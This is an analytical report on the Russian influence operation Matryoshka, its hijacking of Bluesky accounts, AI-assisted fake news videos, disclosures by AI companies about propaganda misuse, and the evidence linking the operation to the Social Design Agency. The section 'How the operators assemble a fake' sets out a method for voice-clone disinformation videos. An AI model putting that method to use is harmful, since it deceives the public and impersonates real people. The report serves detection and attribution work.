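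Matryoshka had already tried to provoke the same audience in early 2025, when it circulated invented quotes in which European politicians attacked Trump. ISD's analysts considered these more dangerous than the wilder stories about murder plots and paedophilia, because the quotes were plausible enough that readers could not dismiss them at once. The story on Wood's account falls between the two in plausibility. Its claim of a Ukrainian link to the attack was extreme, but the attack was real, and many people were looking for news about the suspect.

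### The Canadian police official

The New York Times described the Canadian police video on the Hollywood filmmaker's account as "doctored by artificial intelligence". It did not name the official or the police force, or quote the supposed criticism of Macron. No fact-checking organisation appears to have published a check of the clip, so the newspaper's one-sentence description is the only public evidence of what it contained.

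"Doctored" suggests that the operators started with a genuine recording, which would fit their past practice. In about 40 per cent of the videos in its 2025 sample, ISD found what appeared to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers with AI-generated speech added. If the Canadian clip was made this way, the operators would have taken footage of a real official talking about something else, perhaps a local investigation or a road safety campaign, and replaced or extended what the official said.

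The operation presumably wanted viewers to think that Macron's failings were obvious even to a professional with no stake in French politics. A police officer carries authority, and hardly anyone in France or the United States would recognise a particular Canadian officer's face or voice. ISD suggested that the operation often used academics for the same reason, since they seem authoritative but are seldom familiar to the public. Choosing Canada may also have helped because a Canadian official could plausibly speak either English or French.

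The clip also had an obvious weakness, because police officers who speak for their force rarely comment on foreign presidents. The quickest way for a suspicious viewer to check the video would have been to contact the force.

Finding the original recording would be better still. A fact-checker could run a still from the opening seconds through an image search and look through the police force's video channels for the same uniform, background and gestures. If the original turned up, comparing the two soundtracks would show what the operators had changed. Even if Bluesky has deleted the post, a copy of the fake may still be on X, because Matryoshka reuses its videos across platforms. About 80 per cent of the posts on X in ISD's 2025 sample were still available when the analysts wrote.

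Researchers have traced a very similar Matryoshka video to its original footage. In the WIRED article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, David Gilbert describes a February 2025 clip in which Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier, seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right Alternative for Germany. In the original video, from the university's official YouTube channel, Bourdon was talking about a social science prize she had won.

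The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact examined a clip in which false audio made Macron seem to complain that Trump had told police to stop him in a New York street. It traced the footage to a Bloomberg interview about EU spending and bank mergers, recorded more than a year before the incident. The clip has no known connection to Matryoshka, but it illustrates why finding the original is such strong evidence. The original shows what the person really said, whereas detection software can only estimate how likely it is that a voice is artificial.

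### How the operators assemble a fake

A typical voice-clone video begins with a few seconds of genuine footage of a person speaking to a camera. Universities, police forces and broadcasters publish plenty of such footage. For celebrities, the operators have used Cameo, a website where fans pay well-known people to record personal messages. These recordings are particularly convenient because the celebrity is alone, looks straight into the lens and speaks informally.

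The operators then clone the person's voice. Voice-cloning software analyses features such as pitch, accent and rhythm in a recording of the person's speech, then uses a similar voice to read out any text the operators type. A short recording is often enough, and it usually comes from the same video as the face.

After the opening seconds, the picture changes to stock footage or still images while the cloned voice continues. If the speaker stayed on screen, the lips would have to match the new words, which takes more work and leaves more errors for viewers to notice. Showing a parliament or a street protest instead avoids this problem. Television news uses the same technique, so most viewers are unlikely to find the change strange. They have already seen the speaker talk and will tend to assume that they are still hearing the same person.

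Finally, the operators add a news organisation's logo and perhaps its usual colours and typeface. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes 16 videos made this way. They combined real footage of American celebrities, including Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd, with altered sound and a CNN logo, and urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. The logo suggests that journalists have already checked the material and explains why a celebrity's political appeal is in a stranger's feed.

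Many of the fakes don't use a cloned voice. Most of the videos in ISD's 2025 sample placed a media outlet's logo on a clip that made false claims. The operators also forge still images, including newspaper front pages and headlines. Some of their pictures show graffiti that probably never existed. One appeared to show a building in California with a painting of Volodymyr Zelensky tearing up the word "USAID", the name of the US foreign aid agency. It gave the impression that local people had turned against Ukraine.

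Other Russian operations besides Matryoshka also use the names of news organisations. According to NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, Russia's use of this tactic against the West rose by 850 per cent in a year. The rise may have started from a low base, and the figure does not measure how many people saw the fakes. The tactic is attractive because anyone can copy a logo in seconds, while a new propaganda outlet would need years to earn the trust that people already place in the BBC or Reuters.

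### What researchers had documented by mid-2025

Two studies from the year before the hijackings describe Matryoshka's production in the most detail. ISD's *Stolen voices* covers 135 pieces of content posted on X from January to March 2025, in ten languages and aimed at ten countries. Germany, which held a federal election that February, was the most frequent target, followed by France. About a third of the videos were in French.

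The operators used the logos of 81 organisations or the voices of people associated with them. More than three quarters were media outlets, universities or law enforcement agencies, most often French, British or German. The videos carried the logos of 28 outlets. The logo of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle appeared most often, in 15 videos, followed by those of the BBC, Sky News and the French magazine Le Point. Academics were about four times as likely as people from other sectors to have their voices cloned.

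ISD acknowledged that its sample has limits. Its analysts found posts partly by searching for stories and countries that Russian operations commonly target, so they could have missed fakes on unexpected subjects. X also removed some posts before the analysts could save them. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the operators made their fakes than of exactly how much attention each country received. The study also does not cover Bluesky separately, although the operators often posted the same material there.

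CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a London nonprofit that tracks disinformation, published a broader study in June 2025. It followed Matryoshka across Telegram, X, Bluesky and TikTok from September 2024 to May 2025. The researchers had found 230 separate items, including pictures, videos, QR codes and fake websites, between July 2023 and June 2024, or about 19 a month. In the later period they found 587, or at least 65 a month. By then the operators had misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions.

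The number of videos rose from 150 to 367, and the researchers judged that most of the later ones used AI. They attributed the growth largely to cheap or free AI tools that anyone can use. The tools let the operators tell one false story in several formats and languages, a practice the researchers called "content amalgamation". Someone who saw a video, a picture and a headline about the same story might mistake them for independent confirmation.

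This explanation is plausible, but the counts alone don't prove it. The SDA or another contractor might have hired more people, and researchers were probably better at finding the operation's output after a year of studying it. Videos made up about 65 per cent of the items in the first period and 63 per cent in the second, so the operators were making more videos and more of the other items too, which could result from better tools, a larger staff or both.

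The only AI tool the researchers identified with some confidence was Flux, a program from the German company Black Forest Labs that makes pictures from written descriptions. They examined images that supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris. A detection service gave a 99 per cent likelihood that some of these images came from Flux. The researchers then made very similar pictures by giving Flux descriptions such as "angry Muslim men".

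Neither test is conclusive, because detectors make mistakes and different image generators can produce similar results, but together they are good evidence. Black Forest Labs told WIRED that it marks generated images with hidden data about their origin so that platforms can recognise them. Aleksandra Atanasova of Reset Tech said the images she and her colleagues reviewed contained no such data. Saving an image in another format or taking a screenshot can remove this data, so its absence is not evidence for or against the use of Flux, and the safeguard does little to stop people who want to hide where a picture came from.

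### How much of the work does AI do?

Estimates of AI's share depend on what researchers count.

| Source | Material | What counts as AI | Share of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckFirst | Several platforms, September 2024 to May 2025 | Any AI technology | More than half |
| ISD | X, January to March 2025 | AI speech added to apparently real footage of a person | About 40 per cent |
| Maristany de las Casas | X, June to September 2026, German elections | Apparent AI voiceovers, cloned or generic | About 40 per cent |
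| Hijacked Bluesky accounts | April and May 2026 | No published analysis | Unknown |

The two figures of 40 per cent measure different things, so they are not evidence of a steady trend. The German figure includes artificial voices that only sound like a news presenter, whereas the 2025 figure covers only speech added to footage of a particular person. The later estimate is also tentative, since its author wrote that the videos "seem" to use AI voices. It implies that about 60 per cent had no apparent AI voiceover, although some of those may have included AI-generated pictures or machine-translated text.

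No comparable share is known for the Bluesky posts. Journalists described only a few of the fakes, and explicitly called only the Canadian police clip an AI fake. The videos on Gilbert's and Wood's accounts may have used AI voices too, but journalists mentioned only a simulated news report and a short video with a false caption. Anyone with ordinary editing software could have made both.

Older techniques can be just as misleading. During France's snap election of 2024, Russian propaganda channels spread a video of a fire that left-wing protesters had supposedly started in Bobigny, near Paris. Local authorities had to deny the story. The video, which Lyndell attributes to the network around the SDA, combined footage of the protests with footage of an earlier fire. Software that looks for artificial images would have found nothing wrong, because both scenes were real and the deception lay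 in their order.

AI saves the most labour where the operators would otherwise need a particular skill. Without a voice clone, they would have to find someone to imitate Isabelle Bourdon or leave her out. Image generators replace an illustrator or a staged photograph. The operators may also use AI for planning, since Lyndell reports that the political strategists in the SDA's network use it to identify each country's most sensitive issues. A strategist could get much the same list from a newspaper, but AI would help a small team that has to switch quickly between France, Armenia and Germany.

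People still seem to do much of the remaining work, which includes choosing the story, finding footage and obtaining accounts. None of these tasks requires AI. CheckFirst and Reset Tech found that the operators had not used AI to write their emails to fact-checkers, though a chatbot could easily have done so. The researchers also saw no sign of custom-built tools.

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examined Matryoshka, Doppelgänger and several other operations in its report *Cheap Tricks*. It concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of such campaigns, but that the content remained unsophisticated. Matryoshka's operators seem to accept this trade-off. They reuse old videos with new messages, including one of the actor James Marsters that first opposed arms for Ukraine and later called for the division of Germany. This approach suits operators who publish many fakes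 and hope a few will spread.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI companies can sometimes see propaganda before it reaches a social network, because propagandists use their models to make it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed several cases in September 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the Bluesky hijackings. According to a news report carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, the company described nine cases of networks that posed as ordinary people to push political views. The networks originated in Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions.

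Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) mentions pro-Kremlin Claude users who were spreading disinformation in Africa and Moldova. CheckFirst found in 2025 that Matryoshka had also targeted Moldova, but other Russian operations have too, so the shared target is not enough to connect the Claude users with the people who hijacked the Bluesky accounts.

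In August, OpenAI described a separate Russian campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The company reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The users wrote their instructions in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs of where they came from. They used it to write comments for X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram, and to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

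Much of the institute's website did not depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, sometimes credited to the wrong author. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia, and it published hostile reports on France, Germany and the EU. Like Matryoshka, the campaign borrowed the authority of real experts and institutions. But OpenAI called it new and previously unreported, and did not mention Matryoshka or the SDA in its account.

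OpenAI's other 2026 reports add little about this case. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is about China. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes more generally how such groups usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, which matches what researchers have found about Matryoshka.

No AI company appears to have publicly identified Matryoshka's operators among its users. Each company sees only what people do with its own services, and the operators may get their cloned voices and generated pictures, Matryoshka's best-documented uses of AI, from other companies. They could also run some versions of Flux on their own computers, where its maker, Black Forest Labs, would not see the results. Companies that sell voice cloning would be better placed to help. If Clemson or Bluesky gave them copies of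 the fakes, they could search their records for the same audio and perhaps find the accounts that ordered it.

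## How strong is the evidence that the Social Design Agency was behind it?

The New York Times and AFP reported that Clemson University had linked the hijackings to the SDA, but neither described the evidence. The attribution combines four claims: that the posts came from Matryoshka, that Matryoshka is Russian, that the SDA runs it, and that the Kremlin ordered the work. Each claim needs its own evidence, since Matryoshka could be Russian, for example, without being run by the SDA.

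### How investigators attribute an operation

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that NATO StratCom COE helped to develop in 2022. The method sorts evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence includes IP addresses, website registrations and payment transactions. Behavioural evidence covers how operators work, including when they post and how their accounts pass material to one another. Contextual evidence covers the content of the posts, the political events around them and who stands to gain. Investigators then assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether to name anyone in public.

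Any of this evidence may come from open sources, a company's own data, or secret intelligence. In the Bluesky case, outside researchers could read the posts, but only Bluesky could see which IP addresses the intruders had used. An intelligence service might have intercepted the operators' own messages.

Leaked documents are hard to classify under this scheme because they start as private records and become an open source once journalists publish them. They can also contain both technical evidence, such as a server address in a screenshot, and contextual evidence, such as a memo on how to divide French voters.

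Smith and colleagues compare attribution to working out who painted a picture. Investigators of cyberattacks can often look for particular tools that intruders reuse, much as an art expert looks for a painter's brushstrokes. Propaganda offers weaker clues, since anybody can copy a logo or criticise Macron. Sometimes investigators can establish only the country from which an operation was run. With better evidence they can name an organisation and show that it was acting for a government, and in the best cases they can name individuals. Clemson named a company, which requires considerably more evidence than naming a country.

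The method also grades a state's involvement by whether it encourages, shapes or coordinates an operation. In one case study, of a campaign about corruption in Ukraine, Smith and colleagues combined all three kinds of evidence and concluded with high confidence that Russia's role lay somewhere between shaping and coordinating. They advise investigators to disclose how confident they are and where their evidence has gaps. The New York Times and AFP articles give no confidence level for Clemson's conclusion about the SDA.

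### Did the posts come from Matryoshka?

The few posts that journalists have described look like Matryoshka's work. They attacked Ukraine or Macron with fake news reports and an altered video of an official. Clemson's researchers had also studied Matryoshka on Bluesky a year earlier, so they were well placed to recognise it.

However, a stolen logo alone cannot identify Matryoshka, because other Russian operations also make fake news videos. Operation Undercut does, according to Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024). RFE/RL described a fake Al Arabiya report at the centre of another case, the false story that President Zelensky had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. The gnidaproject researchers attribute what appears to be the same campaign to Storm-1516.

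VIGINUM found a much more distinctive pattern on X in 2024. Two or three accounts would publish a fake within minutes of one another. About 30 to 45 minutes later, two or three others would begin sharing it in replies to newsrooms and fact-checkers, averaging one reply every 45 seconds. They continued for several hours, working through each country's targets in what seemed to be a fixed order. Different operations are unlikely to arrive at the same routine by chance, though they might easily choose the same logo.

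Nobody has published an analysis showing whether the hijacked Bluesky accounts followed a similar routine. The simplest public test would be to check whether known Matryoshka accounts on X posted the same video files. Clemson may well have done this, but it has not released the posts.

Joseph Bodnar of ISD, which has followed Matryoshka closely, offers some independent support. He treated the hijackings as the operation's work when he spoke to AFP, but he did not say that he had examined the hijacked accounts himself. His remarks are therefore better treated as a second expert opinion than as a second investigation.

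### Is Matryoshka Russian?

The best public evidence comes from tracing where the fakes first appeared. With one exception, the forged reports, screenshots and graffiti that VIGINUM examined had been on Russian-language Telegram channels before they reached X. A fake BFMTV report about the Eurovision Song Contest, for example, was on Telegram on 11 May 2024 and on X two days later. Pictures of antisemitic graffiti in Paris reached X five days after they appeared on Telegram.

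Three of the channels seemed to have different administrators and editorial lines, yet they often published these fakes with identical Russian text, under headings such as "from a subscriber". VIGINUM inferred that someone outside the channels was supplying the material. The administrators may have taken money to post it, as is common among pro-Kremlin channels. One of the three directed advertisers to an intermediary who ran his own Telegram channel offering paid placement.

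This evidence ties the fakes to Russian-language propaganda more firmly than their content does, because a forger elsewhere could copy the Kremlin's arguments but would have more trouble getting material onto these channels first. However, VIGINUM suspected that the fakes were originally meant for Russian speakers and that Matryoshka's operators then reused them with little effort against Western newsrooms. If so, the people who made the fakes and the people who posted them on X may have had different employers.

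The operators have promoted a rival explanation, that Matryoshka is a Ukrainian project. In September 2024, an account in the network that Alethea investigated attributed this claim to Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, in a video with Microsoft's branding. Higgins publicly condemned the video as fake.

Researchers are more careful about the role of the Russian state. Maristany de las Casas calls Matryoshka a Russian operation "aligned with the Kremlin", and Recorded Future used the term "Russia-aligned" in 2024. "Aligned" describes whose interests an operation serves, not who pays for it. In August 2026, three months after Clemson's conclusion became public, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle wrote that no definitive link to the Russian state had been established. The evidence that the operation is Russian can still be strong, because a private group in Moscow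 could also serve the Kremlin's interests.

### What have Clemson and dTeam published about the SDA?

Neither group appears to have published any evidence for the SDA link. The New York Times article, as reprinted by The Star, and the AFP report in Arab News give only the groups' conclusion. The SDA did not answer the New York Times's request for comment.

Nor does the summary of the earlier Bluesky study by Fecher and colleagues, which Clemson published in March 2026, mention the SDA.

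The news reports also leave Clemson's reasoning unclear. The researchers may have found something that tied the hijacked accounts directly to the SDA, or they may have recognised Matryoshka's work and named the SDA because they already believed that it ran Matryoshka. In the second case, the conclusion would be only as strong as the older research linking the SDA to Matryoshka.

Clemson may have good reasons for not publishing more. Smith and colleagues note that investigators sometimes withhold an attribution altogether to protect their sources, and that naming somebody can expose researchers to lawsuits or make them targets. Clemson may be protecting a private source inside Bluesky or a government, or the account owners.

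Linvill and Warren's long record of exposing Russian operations is a reason to take their conclusion seriously. To check it, outsiders would need more specific evidence, such as a login from an address the SDA is known to use, a draft of one of the Bluesky videos in the company's files, or an invoice for stolen accounts.

### Why did researchers already suspect the company?

VIGINUM had proposed a connection in June 2024, based on two clues. The first was a resemblance between Matryoshka's fake reports and earlier videos from Doppelgänger, which French officials call RRN after one of its websites, Recent Reliable News. In March 2023, Doppelgänger had used Facebook ads to spread a video that carried the logo of the newspaper Le Figaro and claimed that the United States and Britain had sabotaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Another video with Le Figaro's logo followed on X that October. VIGINUM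 thought the similarities suggested that the same people might have made the fakes for both operations.

The other clue was the Telegram channel @sheyhtamir1974, one of the three that shared identical text. It appeared several times on the dashboards of an organisation called "Centre S", in documents published by The Washington Post. The newspaper reported that the centre might have ties to the Presidential Administration and was supposed to coordinate influence operations abroad. It also reported suspicions that the administration had subcontracted some of its work to the SDA and Structura.

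This evidence links the Telegram channels to the company only indirectly. A channel may have appeared on a dashboard because the centre supplied it with material, or only because somebody there was monitoring it. VIGINUM presented the shared authorship as a hypothesis and stated that no technical evidence yet linked Matryoshka to whoever had made the channels' content.

Later publications sometimes left out the intermediate steps in this attribution. In its full report, Alethea expressed moderate confidence that the network of X accounts it studied was related to Matryoshka, and noted that other researchers had associated Matryoshka with Doppelgänger and attributed Doppelgänger to the SDA. In its shorter summary of the case, Alethea applied "moderate confidence" to the SDA attribution itself. But each additional step makes the overall attribution less certain. If two independent links each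 have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 64 per cent.

Analysts also disagreed about whether Matryoshka was a separate operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia’s DoppelGänger Campaign Manipulates Social Media*, which reports on work by the security company Sekoia, calls it a Doppelgänger campaign. Recorded Future's analysts considered the two related but probably distinct. They cited EU DisinfoLab's view that the operations used different methods but shared some Telegram channels and social media accounts. The case against the SDA would be very strong if Matryoshka were part of Doppelgänger. If the operations only shared some channels and accounts, the SDA might have run both, or two contractors might have used the same suppliers.

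Alethea also noticed that on or shortly after 4 September 2024, the day the US government made public its court filing about the SDA and Doppelgänger, some accounts in the network switched to blaming Ukraine for Doppelgänger and related operations. The fake Higgins video appeared six days later. A separate group of at least 420 automated accounts helped to spread such posts. The SDA's employees would have had a motive to shift the blame, but so would any other pro-Kremlin team, because the filing accused the Russian government as well as the company.

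### What Operation Undercut adds

Recorded Future's work on Undercut is a useful comparison because the analysts could match some of the operation's posts to the SDA's own files. They searched for identical content and found more than 500 accounts on several platforms that had been active since at least December 2023. These accounts posted on weekdays during Russian office hours and were silent on 7 January, Orthodox Christmas, and on 9 May, when Russia marks its victory over Nazi Germany.

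The cartoons are stronger evidence of the SDA's involvement than the Moscow working hours, which don't identify an employer. Some accounts had posted drawings that looked almost identical to cartoons in leaked SDA documents, with the same fonts and the same caricatures of Zelensky and Uncle Sam. These accounts also posted Undercut's videos. For example, an account named "Alisha Benjamin" on the entertainment site 9gag posted a Zelensky cartoon and several videos found only in Undercut. The accounts that posted both therefore link the SDA's files to the rest of the operation.

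No comparable link between the SDA's files and Matryoshka appears to be public. Recorded Future compared Undercut's methods to Matryoshka's because both used AI-assisted videos that imitated news organisations. But it treated them as separate operations, calling Matryoshka "another Russian influence operation", so its finding that the SDA ran Undercut does not cover Matryoshka.

Recorded Future found it almost certain that the SDA was running Undercut, even though Undercut differs from Doppelgänger in its accounts, technical infrastructure and delivery methods. The SDA could therefore have run Matryoshka too, even though Matryoshka's short videos look very different from Doppelgänger's copied websites.

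### What do the leaked documents show?

Journalists and researchers have described three sets of SDA material. The sets are consistent about how the company works but contain little direct evidence about Matryoshka.

*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) is the broadest study, written by two researchers at Lund University and published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. It uses more than 3,000 leaked documents to examine the SDA's internal communication, methods, funding and objectives. It covers Doppelgänger and the company's wider network, and treats the SDA as one of several actors in a long-running information war by the Russian state. The study is strong evidence that the company had the staff and backing for an operation like Matryoshka, but that capacity does not show that the SDA ran it.

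The files that Delfi Estonia obtained in 2026 are fewer but more recent. Laine and colleagues describe several dozen, which cover operations in 2025 and plans for 2026. Officials and SDA employees exchanged project reports in a workplace chat under names such as "Bruce Lee" and "Immanuel Kant". A staff directory in the leak identified one user as Sofia Zakharova of the Presidential Administration.

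Outside events support the authenticity of some of the files. One contains previously unpublished photographs of the pigs' heads that vandals left at mosques around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court later convicted three men over the attack. In another file, Zakharova reports that a retired French general's statement saying that Russia is winning is ready. About three months later, the Russian state news agency TASS published an interview with him with a similar message.

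The SDA's leaked plans for 2026 include a project called "AI News", which was to produce hundreds of videos for France across six social networks. Another file proposes using a Russian-language news site to turn voters against Pashinyan before Armenia's June election. France and Armenia were also the two main subjects of the hijacked Bluesky accounts. This overlap in countries and timing is the best contextual evidence in the leak, but it is weak because any contractor working to the Kremlin's priorities that spring would probably have been assigned the same two countries.

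Neither Laine and colleagues nor gnidaproject mentions Matryoshka or Bluesky in describing the leak. This is only weak evidence against the SDA's involvement, since a few dozen files cannot cover everything a large contractor does, and its employees would not necessarily use a name that outsiders had invented. A description of fake news videos aimed at fact-checkers, or of purchased accounts, would be stronger evidence of its involvement than the word "Matryoshka".

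The third body of material, the hacked correspondence between the company and the Presidential Administration that Lyndell described in October 2026, gives the fullest picture of the people involved. The administration and Ilya Gambashidze, the SDA's founder, set up a team in 2022 to spread Russian arguments in "unfriendly countries". The team grew to hundreds of people, including Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the university that trains many Russian diplomats. They had the skills that Matryoshka needs. Some wrote stories in several languages and passed them off as Western journalism, while designers made deepfakes.

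The June 2024 order for material against the Paris Olympics also fits Matryoshka's choice of targets, but it probably did not start Matryoshka's campaign against the Games. The operation had been attacking them for months, and VIGINUM's June 2024 report already described a Matryoshka fake that used the CIA's branding to warn of terrorism there. The order could still have been a request for more such material.

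Lyndell calls the whole team Doppelgänger, so the correspondence is hard to use as evidence about any one of the team's projects. A file about "Doppelgänger" could refer to copied websites, Matryoshka's videos, or neither.

The specialists who interpret this material are also a small group. James Pamment co-wrote both the Lund study and the report that tested the attribution method, and he commented on the 2026 leak for Laine and colleagues. This is not improper, but agreement between publications may reflect fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

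### Does the evidence point to the GRU instead?

The hypothesis about the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, concerns Storm-1516. It rests partly on Zakharova's chats with somebody who used the name "Edward Bernays". They discussed sabotage in Western countries that was meant to attract press coverage, including the attack with the pigs' heads. A source in the Presidential Administration had told the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, that GRU officers organised similar operations. gnidaproject therefore thinks Bernays is very likely connected to the GRU.

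Zakharova sent the same person the report on Pashinyan's supposed villa and another on a false story about corruption around Zelensky, which gnidaproject also attributes to Storm-1516. The chats are good evidence that somebody was reporting the operation's results to a Kremlin official, but Bernays's connection to the GRU is less certain.

Separately, the US Treasury found that a GRU unit had given money and guidance to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia, worked with the centre and ran fake news sites for Storm-1516 before the 2024 US election. According to The Washington Post, a GRU officer named Yuriy Khoroshenky supervised them.

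Even so, researchers have not agreed on which organisation is behind Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll factory that Yevgeny Prigozhin financed. VIGINUM, which has analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations, tracks it separately from Matryoshka.

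None of this evidence directly concerns Matryoshka, which gnidaproject's article on the leak does not mention. Breaking into accounts by trying leaked passwords does not require the skills of an intelligence service, and the propagandists may have bought the accounts from someone else. The GRU could still have had a role, but the published evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the SDA.

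### Could several contractors have shared the work?

The Presidential Administration may divide the work among contractors, which would help explain the competing attributions. In a 2025 review of Russian operations about the war in Ukraine, VIGINUM found that the Russian government subcontracts some of them to private actors. Julia Smirnova of CeMAS, a German research centre that studies disinformation and extremism, also points to the administration's use of contractors.

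The directory in the 2026 leak supports this view. Besides SDA employees and Kremlin officials, it lists the head of the Internet Development Institute and a man who works for both that institute and Dialog, another contractor to the administration. gnidaproject concluded that the chat server probably served the Kremlin's whole system for producing propaganda for foreign audiences. If so, a document from the server may not describe the SDA's own work, even though the files are known as an SDA leak.

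RFE/RL's journalists linked the Burj Khalifa story to the SDA because the leak included a report about it, but gnidaproject is certain that the Storm-1516 team wrote the reports in question. The Burj Khalifa report also mentions 19 "project contractors" who shared the story abroad. One organisation may have planned the campaign and another may have made the video, while paid outsiders seem to have helped spread it.

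Something similar apparently happened with the Stars of David painted on buildings in Paris in 2023. The Dossier Center's source said GRU agents organised the painting, while VIGINUM found that bots associated with the SDA were one of the main channels for spreading photographs of it. Researchers would probably have named either the GRU or the SDA, depending on whether they studied only the painting or only the bots.

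Matryoshka could work the same way. The SDA might make the videos, a dealer might supply the accounts, and a third team might post them. This would explain why Matryoshka's fakes resemble Doppelgänger's and why the two operations share channels but otherwise behave differently. It would also fit VIGINUM's suspicion that the operators on X were reusing material made for Russian Telegram. Clemson could then be right about the SDA even if the people who logged in to the Bluesky accounts worked for someone else.

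The weakness of this explanation is that a system of contractors could be made to fit almost any finding, whether the evidence pointed to the SDA, the GRU or an unknown company. To be useful, the explanation has to lead to predictions that could be wrong. If the SDA only makes the videos, for instance, its files should contain scripts and drafts but no lists of stolen passwords. If it also runs the accounts, its payment records or Bluesky's login data should show that.

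### Did the Kremlin order it?

The evidence that the Kremlin directs the SDA is much stronger than the evidence that it ordered this campaign. The 2024 US court filing singled out Sergei Kiriyenko, the senior official Zakharova seems to defer to. The British government also says that the Kremlin funds the company and gives it tasks. *Projects 2026*, a translation of one of the leaked planning files, describes some reports as reaching Russia's "top official", possibly President Putin.

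The chats suggest that officials supervised the agency closely. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova drew up questions for Gambashidze and Nikolai Tupikin of Structura, including whether they worked for foreign intelligence services. Another user sent her updates on how often Gambashidze came to the office. A company watched this closely is unlikely to run a large foreign operation for years without officials knowing.

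But officials may know about an operation without choosing its methods. The Olympics order named a subject and some themes, and left the recipient to come up with the material. "Bernays" had also sent Zakharova a specification for discrediting Norway as host of an international internet conference in 2025, which suggested false stories about illegal migration and a shortage of accommodation. Storm-1516 instead spread a story about an environmental disaster in a river near the venue.

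If Matryoshka works like this, an official may have asked for material on France and Armenia, and the operators may themselves have decided to use stolen Bluesky accounts. That decision could have been a practical one, like buying a new batch of accounts after Bluesky closed the old ones. No published document contains an order to hijack accounts or approval for doing so.

It is also possible that nobody in the Kremlin ordered the campaign. According to VIGINUM's 2025 review, some private actors pay for operations themselves, hoping for financial or political rewards. That is less likely here because Matryoshka has lasted since 2023 and seems to need a regular staff, though a contractor with other state income could probably afford it.

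### How much confidence does the evidence support?

In the table below, "high" means the claim is probably true and no alternative has comparable support. "Moderate" means the claim is more likely than not to be true, but a realistic alternative remains. These ratings are based on public evidence, and Clemson may have private evidence that would justify higher ones.

| Claim | Confidence | What would change it |
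|---|---|---|
| The posts came from Matryoshka | High | Matching videos and posting times from known Matryoshka accounts would nearly settle it |
| Matryoshka is Russian | Very high | Proof that somebody outside Russia supplied the Telegram channels would lower it |
| The SDA runs Matryoshka | Moderate | Drafts, payments or logins traceable to the company would raise it; the same evidence for another contractor would lower it |
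| The Kremlin ordered the work | Moderate for a general commission, low for the hijackings themselves | A written assignment or approval would raise it; evidence of private funding would lower it |

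## How did Bluesky find and remove the posts?

Bluesky's rules forbid groups of accounts from working together under false pretences, so the company could take down a fake news video without deciding whether the SDA had made it.

Bluesky deleted posts, suspended some accounts until their owners reset them, and advised users to choose strong passwords and turn on two-factor authentication. Suspending an account and requiring a reset is more thorough than deleting a post, which leaves the intruder with a working password. Bluesky does not appear to have explained why it suspended some accounts and only deleted posts from others.

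### How moderation works on Bluesky

Bluesky's transparency report for 2025 gives the fullest public description of its methods, though it covers the year before the hijackings. Software flagged 2.54 million possible violations in 2025. It looks for behavior typical of known spam and bot networks, compares uploads with a database of known child abuse images, and uses machine-learning models trained for moderation. Bluesky can remove strong matches immediately. Human moderators decide less certain cases and handle most complaints about harassment or hate speech, where context matters more.

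In 2025 the company also hired an analyst to investigate influence operations, and it worked with independent researchers and public-sector partners on those investigations. Its investigators look more at how accounts behave and are connected than at what their posts claim. This makes sense for Matryoshka, because one person who shares a false story about French police may simply believe it, but if thirty strangers upload the same video within an hour, somebody is probably coordinating them.

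Bluesky has not said how many of the hijacked accounts it found with its own software and how many outside monitors reported to it. It suspended Pamela Wood's account within about three days of the attack described in the fake video, but Ben Gilbert's post stayed up until the New York Times contacted him. The reporters probably learned of the post from Clemson or dTeam. If so, outside monitors had found a post that Bluesky had missed or not yet dealt with.

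### What the removal figures cover

In late May 2026, Bluesky said it had removed 8,526 accounts for state-backed influence activity since May 2025, most of them within hours of their first post. It had removed 4,907 of the accounts in 2026, a pace Arab News reported as roughly double the previous year's.

Subtracting the 2026 removals from the total leaves 3,619, the same number the transparency report gives for 2025. Bluesky therefore seems to have counted no such removals before May 2025, although Matryoshka's impersonation accounts were already active on the platform that January. The 2025 removal rate is therefore best calculated over the eight months from May to December.

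| Period | Accounts removed | Length | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | 3,619 | 8 months | About 450 |
| January to about 27 May 2026 | 4,907 | 4.9 months | About 1,000 |

The 2026 rate is about 2.2 times the earlier one, or about 2.0 times if Bluesky started counting at the end of May 2025 instead of the beginning, so the claim of doubling holds either way. Dividing the 2025 figure by twelve months would wrongly make the increase look more than threefold.

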